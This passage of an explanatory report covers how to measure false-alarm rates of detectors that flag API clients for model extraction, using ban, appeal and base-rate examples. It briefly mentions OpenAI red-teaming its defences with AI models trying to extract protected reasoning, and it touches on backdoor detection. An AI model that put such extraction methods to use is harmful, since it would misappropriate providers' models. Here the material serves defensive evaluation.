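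The charge would be small for most clients, but the tighter usage limits for repeated attempts could do more harm. If a company reruns the same regression test every night, the classifier might block the same harmless prompt each time, and the company's record would show 30 attempts after a month. At the same error rate, clients that send more requests would also accumulate wrong blocks faster, so it matters whether the limits depend on the number of blocked requests or on their share of the client's traffic.

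### An accusation posted on Hacker News

On 24 November 2026, a Hacker News user asked how a company can prove that it isn't distilling Anthropic's models. According to KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, the user wrote that Anthropic had accused their company of collecting Claude's answers to train its own model, and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The user said that the company trained no models. They suspected that its automated regression benchmarks, which ran every time the company changed its AI settings, had prompted the accusation.

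The story is unverified. The anonymous poster didn't publish Anthropic's message or add anything further in the discussion, which drew nearly 100 direct replies. Anthropic had not commented publicly by 26 November.

The suspected cause is plausible, because a program that runs regression tests sends many similar requests and stores the answers systematically, as an extractor does when collecting training data. But this false alarm would be caused by repetition, and rerunning an identical test doesn't increase a client's coverage under Kesarwani and colleagues' monitor, as calculated earlier. Even if every detail of the complaint is true, it is weak evidence that providers penalize clients for querying widely.

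Several people in the discussion suggested that somebody had stolen the company's access key, the secret code that identifies a client's software to the provider. This is plausible, since KIberblick notes that Anthropic's September report describes a market in stolen access. The keys most often come from legitimate customers who accidentally exposed them in public code or in apps. The provider then attributes the thief's queries to the customer.

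An alarm is hard to classify as true or false when someone uses a customer's stolen key for extraction. A rate that counts requests or accounts would treat the alarm as correct, because the account was being used for extraction, but the customer would still be accused of something they hadn't done. Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts, so the theft may not clear them.

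KIberblick advises companies to use separate keys for production, tests and benchmarks, and to log what each process sent and why. A company could also show Anthropic its testing program, with the dated history of changes to the code. This would explain where the queries came from, but it couldn't prove that nobody had later trained a model on the answers. A company may find that very difficult to prove in 24 hours or any other period.

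A second user in the discussion said that Anthropic's system had flagged a subagent, a program to which a main AI agent hands part of its work, for "reasoning extraction" during harmless work on tax forms. Agents often explain their work to one another, so such an error is plausible, but this complaint is as hard to verify as the first. A provider can use the two complaints to decide which kinds of work to test, but can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them, because most clients who never had a problem have no reason to post, and a client caught extracting a model could tell the same story.

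### Bans, appeals and reversals

A count of bans doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because it includes both correct and mistaken bans. OpenAI's mass account closures could reflect a lot of extraction, a low threshold for banning, or both. 新智元 reports that OpenAI tested its defences by having six AI models take turns trying to obtain protected reasoning. That test can reveal extraction that the defences miss, but finding false alarms would require testing them on benign conversations.

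The share of bans that a provider reverses on appeal can be far from the share that were wrong, even though a provider that restores an account has in effect admitted a mistake. The figures below are invented and describe 10,000 bans for suspected extraction.

| | Benign accounts | Extracting accounts |
|---|---|---|
| banned | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| appealed | 1,000 | 800 |
| restored | 600 | 40 |

The provider restores 640 accounts, which is 6.4% of the bans and 36% of the appeals, but 20% of the bans were wrong. The false-alarm rate is the share of all benign accounts that were banned, so it differs from these percentages. It would be 0.2% if the provider had a million benign accounts.

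The reversal figures can also change even if the detector does not. Suppose only 200 of the 2,000 wrongly banned clients appeal, and reviewers again restore 60% of them. Total reversals fall to 160, or 1.6% of bans. A provider that published this figure would appear about four times as accurate as before, although it had banned the same accounts.

During the wave of closures in early November 2026, 机器之心 reported that OpenAI's appeal route was a link in its ban email, but many users complained that they had received no such email. If they were right, some clients may have had no obvious way to appeal. Others may not appeal because they find it easier to open a new account or don't want to send a provider their internal logs.

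Reviewers wrongly reject some appeals and wrongly grant others. In the invented example, they rejected 400 appeals from benign clients and restored access for 40 extractors. A reviewer who sees only the queries has the same difficulty as the detector in telling an extractor from an evaluator who behaves like one. Evidence from outside the queries, such as a contract with the client running the evaluation, could help a lot.

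A provider's total for all appeals would be even harder to interpret, because companies ban accounts for many reasons. According to 机器之心, those reporting closures in November included people who had resold free credits, shared paid accounts, bought subscriptions in cheaper countries or used student verification. A new OpenAI policy due to take effect on 20 November required companies that resell access to its models to get approval. A reseller without approval could therefore lose an appeal even if a detector had wrongly flagged it for extraction.

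NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies that suspect malicious distillation to "subtly alter responses" so that the answers are less useful as training data. If a provider did this to a benign client by mistake, the client probably wouldn't notice, so the provider would receive no appeal and record no reversal.

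## How to measure and compare false-alarm rates

A published false-alarm rate rarely gives a client's chance of facing a false alarm. It may count chunks of queries instead of clients, leave out the clients who query most widely, or come from the same data that set the threshold. A provider with real logs and a researcher with simulated clients can avoid these problems in much the same way. Many of the methods come from intrusion detection, the older practice of watching computer networks for break-ins. (Figures below without a named source are hypothetical.)

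### Deciding what to count

For a client, the most useful figure is the chance that their account will raise at least one alarm in a stated period, such as a year. A rate for a smaller decision unit can look much lower. Juuti and colleagues measured 0.6% for PRADA at one threshold, but that is a share of 50-query chunks, and each simulated client sent about 120 of them. If the chunks were independent, a client's chance of at least one alarm would be

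1 − (1 − 0.006)¹²⁰ ≈ 51%

so about half of all clients would get one.

The share of clients who get an alarm is smaller if alarms cluster on the same clients. With 100 clients, a rate of 0.6% means that 72 of the 12,000 chunks contain an alarm. If these all fell on different clients, 72% of clients would get an alarm. If three clients had 24 each, the share would be 3%, and if one client had all 72, it would be 1%. PRADA's alarms are likely to cluster because it retests a client's whole list of distances after each query, so neighbouring chunks depend on mostly the same data. The chunk rate doesn't measure this clustering, so an evaluator has to count the clients who got an alarm.

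The false-alarm rate and the detection rate should also use the same unit. A detector that flags 0.1% of benign queries and 1% of extraction queries, with independent errors, would raise at least one alarm on almost every extractor who sent 1,000 queries. Its designers could truthfully report nearly 100% detection per account and 0.1% false alarms per query. But the detector would also flag most benign accounts that sent 1,000 queries, as calculated earlier.

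Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, raised the "unit of analysis problem" in detecting computer break-ins. In the paper's example, a small computer network writes a million log records a day, grouped into events of ten records. One false alarm a day is then 1 in 100,000 events but 1 in a million records, so changing the unit makes the rate look ten times better even though the number of alarms is the same.

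### Sampling benign clients

A test needs whole clients, each with all the queries they sent in the period, because a random pool of queries loses the habits that distinguish one client from another. It also needs enough wide-ranging clients. Suppose a detector flags 40% of the 1% of benign clients who query most widely, and 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is

0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.5%

At an overall false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a provider with 100,000 benign clients would see 500 false alarms, and about 400 of them would fall on the 1,000 clients who query widely. A random sample of 500 clients would include only about five of these wide-ranging clients, and there is an 8% chance that none of the five would raise an alarm. It is better to sample 300 wide-ranging clients and 300 others, report the two rates separately, and combine them with the weights in the formula.

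Clients with similar coverage may still differ in their risk, so the evaluator should also break the rate down by type of use. The 1,000 wide-ranging clients might divide like this:

| Type of use | Clients | Clients with a false alarm | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| running benchmarks | 300 | 250 | 83% |
| passing on requests from many users | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| indexing a collection | 300 | 30 | 10% |

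A provider with these results could ask clients to register their benchmark runs, which might prevent most of the false alarms without loosening the threshold for everyone.

Evaluators should sort clients into coverage bands using a measure other than the detector's own score, such as coverage computed with a different encoder or a count of topics. If a detector flags every client above 50% coverage and the bands use the same measure, the false-alarm rate will be 0% in every band below 50% and 100% in every band above it, whatever the clients are like.

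Research on backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, shows how much the benign sample can matter. Researchers usually test backdoor detectors on models they trained themselves, but *SecurityNet* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested them on models that other people had published. One detector, Neural Cleanse, wrongly flagged 20.9% of the models trained on CIFAR-10 and 13.7% of those trained on house numbers. Zhang and colleagues had assumed the published models were clean, and confirmed the errors by inspecting the supposed triggers by hand.

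Confirming that a client is benign is harder, and some cases will stay unclear. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) advise researchers not to remove uncertain cases from test data in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. Suppose 20 of 1,000 apparently benign clients raise an alarm, and 15 of the 20 belong to a group of 30 whose purpose nobody could establish. The false-alarm rate is 2% if all 30 are benign and about 0.5% if all 30 are extractors. Excluding the 30 would also give about 0.5%, which could be far too low because benign clients who resemble extractors are the most likely to be in the unclear group. The evaluator should report both figures.

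Recording why each false alarm happened also helps. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven security operations centres, the teams that review intrusion alarms. Some distinguished alarms with no real event behind them from "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly recognises a pattern that has a legitimate explanation. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data.

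When a coverage detector flags a legitimate client that queries widely, the alarm is usually a benign trigger, because the client really has covered a lot of the space. It still counts as a false alarm, but measuring coverage more accurately wouldn't prevent it.

### Testing on new clients and later weeks

Juuti and colleagues suggest setting PRADA's threshold during a training period with only benign queries, at the strictest level that causes no false alarms. The false-alarm rate on the training clients is therefore always 0%, but a new client may still score as more suspicious than all of them. If the threshold is based on 20 clients and a 21st comes from the same population, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the most suspicious score, so the new client has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of causing a false alarm. With 1,000 training clients, the chance would be about 0.1%.

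Each client's queries should be used either to set the threshold or to measure the false-alarm rate, not both. If an evaluator uses the same clients for both, even by splitting each client's queries at random, the test includes no new clients and can't measure the false-alarm rate for them. Mistakes of this kind are common. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning in security and found that 73% had at least partly used information that wouldn't be available in practice.

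The test data should also come from a later period than the calibration data, since topics drift. Anything fitted to data, including the topic clusters, any fitted processing of the embeddings, and the threshold, should use only the earlier period. Khilar, for example, fitted all of these on the 31 weeks before the final test.

A test on new clients in later weeks measures the false-alarm rate only for new clients, but a provider also has existing ones. If 80% of next month's clients are existing clients with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, and the other 20% are new clients with a rate of 2%, the average is 0.56%. That average describes neither group well, so the provider should report the two rates separately.

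Measurement has to continue after the detector goes into use. Liu and colleagues recommend updating the reference traffic in a controlled way, recalibrating regularly on benign queries, and checking against recent benign data not used to set the threshold. Khilar advises providers to keep a frozen copy of the reference alongside the updated one and to audit how far the threshold drifts.

### Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate

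Detectors with the same nominal false-alarm rate can have very different actual rates. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, actual rates ranged from 0.3% to 16.8%, so a higher detection rate might only have reflected a looser threshold. For a fair comparison, the evaluator adjusts each threshold until every detector flags the same share of benign test clients, say 1%, and compares the detection rates.

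Because this adjustment uses hindsight, the evaluator should also report both rates at the threshold a provider would really have set from past data.

The test also has to be large enough to measure the chosen false-alarm rate. Each of Liu and colleagues' runs had only 50 benign windows for each pair of query sources, so one false alarm already made the rate 2%, and a single run was too small to compare the detectors at 1%.

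A single summary figure can make the worse detector look better. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is especially misleading when extraction is rare. With 100 extractors among a million accounts, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

Arp and colleagues give an example from detecting malicious Android apps. One detector was 99.4% accurate when the harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When both kinds came from Google Play, its accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but its detection rate fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Its false-alarm rate also doubled, from about 0.3% to 0.6%, judging by the published precision figures. In the first test, the detector had partly learned to recognise the app store, since a Google Play web address was among the five features that best separated harmless from malicious apps. Extraction tests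 carry the same risk when their benign queries come from one dataset and their extraction queries from another.

Another common summary is the area under the curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that a random extraction unit scores higher than a random benign one. An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The trouble is that most of the area comes from false-alarm rates that no provider would accept. In Khilar's development weeks, the global stream test had a larger area than the two-scale detector (0.97 against 0.88), although the two-scale detector caught more campaigns at a 1% false-alarm rate. Two hypothetical detectors show how this can happen:

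| False-alarm rate | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 10% |
| 1% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 100% |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 0.91 for A and 0.96 for B. But B overtakes A only at a false-alarm rate somewhere between 1% and 10%, or 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms per 100,000 benign accounts. Arp and colleagues recommend showing the curve only up to a workable false-alarm rate and computing the area for just that part. At false-alarm rates below 1%, A catches 66% of extractors on average and B about 28%. A logarithmic axis makes this end of the curve easier to read.

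Some defences, such as B4B, raise no alarms. An evaluator can compare them at settings where the same share of benign clients lose more than a stated amount of usefulness.

### Uncertainty and the rule of three

When a test produces no false alarms, an evaluator can still work out how high the true rate might be. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms among n independent clients is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

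(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This shortcut is called the rule of three.

| Independent units, none with an alarm | Upper limit for the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | about 12% |
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

When alarms do occur, the 3 becomes about 4.7 for one alarm, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. For example, one alarm among 300 clients gives a measured rate of 0.3% but an upper limit of about 1.6%.

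Each coverage band needs its own limit. If 20 wide-ranging clients trigger no alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate for clients like them is still about 14%, even if another 10,000 clients with narrow interests also trigger none.

The rule only works if the units are independent. Khilar's 960 windows without an alarm came from only 24 weeks, so they give a limit of about 12%, not 0.3%.

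When units from the same client are correlated, a standard correction divides the number of units by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of units per client and r is the correlation between them. With 100 clients, 120 chunks each and a correlation of 0.2, the 12,000 chunks are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. If none raised an alarm, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 0.6% instead of 0.025%.

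Detection rates are uncertain too. Khilar's detection rate for the same kind of campaign varied from 79% to 93% across four runs, more than any single run's margin of error suggested. Khilar therefore compares detectors only within the same run.

### Base rates and precision

A reviewer who receives an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct. This is the detector's precision, which depends on the base rate as well as on the detector:

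precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

If 100 of a provider's million accounts are extracting a model, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 0.3% false-alarm rate raises 95 correct alarms and about 3,000 false ones, so only 3% of its alarms are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could raise no more than 95 false alarms on the 999,900 benign accounts, a rate of about 0.01%.

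Catching all 100 extractors would raise the precision only from 3.1% to 3.2%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 6%.

Axelsson used this argument to show how demanding intrusion detection is. In the small-network example, two of the 100,000 daily events are break-ins. Even if the detector catches both, its false-alarm rate must be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise attacks. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), returned to the argument and called on researchers to analyse false positives as deeply as correct detections.

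A provider won't know its base rate exactly, because some extractors go unnoticed, but it can calculate the precision for several plausible values. The table uses the same million accounts and 95% detection rate, and its middle column uses the same 0.3% false-alarm rate.

| Extractors among a million accounts | Precision | False-alarm rate at which half of alarms are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.001% |
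| 100 | 3% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 1% |

For the same reason, precision measured in an experiment doesn't predict precision in practice unless the experiment has a realistic share of extractors. When Khilar's two-scale detector raised an alarm, 94% to 100% of the accounts it named were extractors, but extractors were far more common in those windows than a provider would expect.

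### What a false alarm costs

The precision a provider needs depends on what it does after an alarm. A provider that only starts a quick review might accept 3,000 false alarms to find 95 extractors, but closing 3,000 legitimate accounts would be much harder to justify.

Whether people can review alarms well when most are false is less certain. Axelsson thought that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false, but this came from studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the question with 51 volunteers at a university. Each judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86%. (The researchers call this percentage the "false alarm rate", but it is a share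 of alarms and not of benign units.)

The 86% group took about 40% longer. The groups did not differ significantly in how many of the real alarms they recognised. But typically only 33% of the alarms that the 86% group passed on for investigation were real, compared with 80% for the 50% group.

The base rate explains part of that gap. The 86% group had 43 false alarms to misjudge and only 7 real ones, while the other group had 25 of each. On average, both groups made the right decision about three-quarters of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false alarms waste time than that they make reviewers careless, and an hour-long session can't show how months of the work would affect reviewers. The error rate is still worrying for benign clients. If reviewers wrongly confirmed a quarter of 3,000 false alarms, 750 benign clients would still be penalized.

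Some professionals seem to tolerate much higher rates. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the team's alarms were false and that staff still had to look at them all. Alahmadi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which analysts didn't consider false positives a significant problem. Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, suggest that analysts grow comfortable with a high rate because it teaches them what normal activity looks like, though they base this partly on personal experience. But a rate that is tolerable for review can evidently be too high for automatic action. Alahmadi and colleagues report that most security centres avoid automatic responses that could disrupt the business because they don't trust the alarms enough.

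Recent advice for model providers is similar. Khilar recommends human review before a provider acts against an account. Liu and colleagues recommend the same and add that clients need a clear way to appeal.

A provider can include these differences when it chooses a threshold, by adding up the cost of both kinds of error:

total cost = false alarms × cost of each + missed extractors × cost of each

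The next table again assumes a million accounts and 100 extractors. A missed extractor costs $10,000. A false alarm costs $10 if it leads to a 20-minute review that clears the client, and $2,000 if it leads to a ban.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms | Missed extractors | Total cost with review | Total cost with bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 10,000 | 1 | $110,000 | $20 million |
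| 0.3% | 95% | 3,000 | 5 | $80,000 | $6.1 million |
| 0.01% | 60% | 100 | 40 | $401,000 | $600,000 |

The middle threshold costs the least when alarms are reviewed, even though 97% of its alarms are false. If alarms trigger automatic bans instead, the strictest threshold is by far the best. Automatic bans at either of the looser thresholds would cost more than having no detector, which would cost $1 million in missed extractors.

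Moving from the strictest threshold to the middle one catches 35 more extractors but raises 2,900 more false alarms, or about 83 for each additional extractor caught. The move is worthwhile if missing an extractor costs more than 83 times as much as a false alarm. In the example, it costs 1,000 times as much when flagged clients are reviewed, but only five times as much when they are banned.

The result is only as accurate as the estimates of harm used to calculate it. A provider that counts only its own lost fees will underestimate the harm of banning a client with unfinished work on the account. Review can also harm the client, since staff may read confidential queries.

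A provider could also wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes a detector useless. If a provider acts only when an account raises alarms in two separate weeks, and errors are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 0.3% to 0.0009%, or about nine benign accounts in a million, while detection falls only from 95% to 90%. But if the same 3,000 benign clients raised an alarm every week, waiting would spare none of them. The provider should therefore measure how often false alarms repeat before it relies on a second alarm.

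### A reporting checklist

A report on a detector's false alarms should state:

- the decision unit, the period it covers and the typical number of units per client
- where the benign clients came from, how many there were, and how the evaluator treated unclear cases
- the false-alarm rate for each coverage band and type of use, with the number of clients in each
- how the calibration and test data differ in clients and dates
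- the nominal and realised false-alarm rates at the threshold a provider would use
- detection rates at the same realised false-alarm rates for every detector, such as 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%
- an upper limit for each false-alarm rate, based on independent units
- precision at several plausible base rates
- what happens after an alarm, and what a mistake costs the provider and the client
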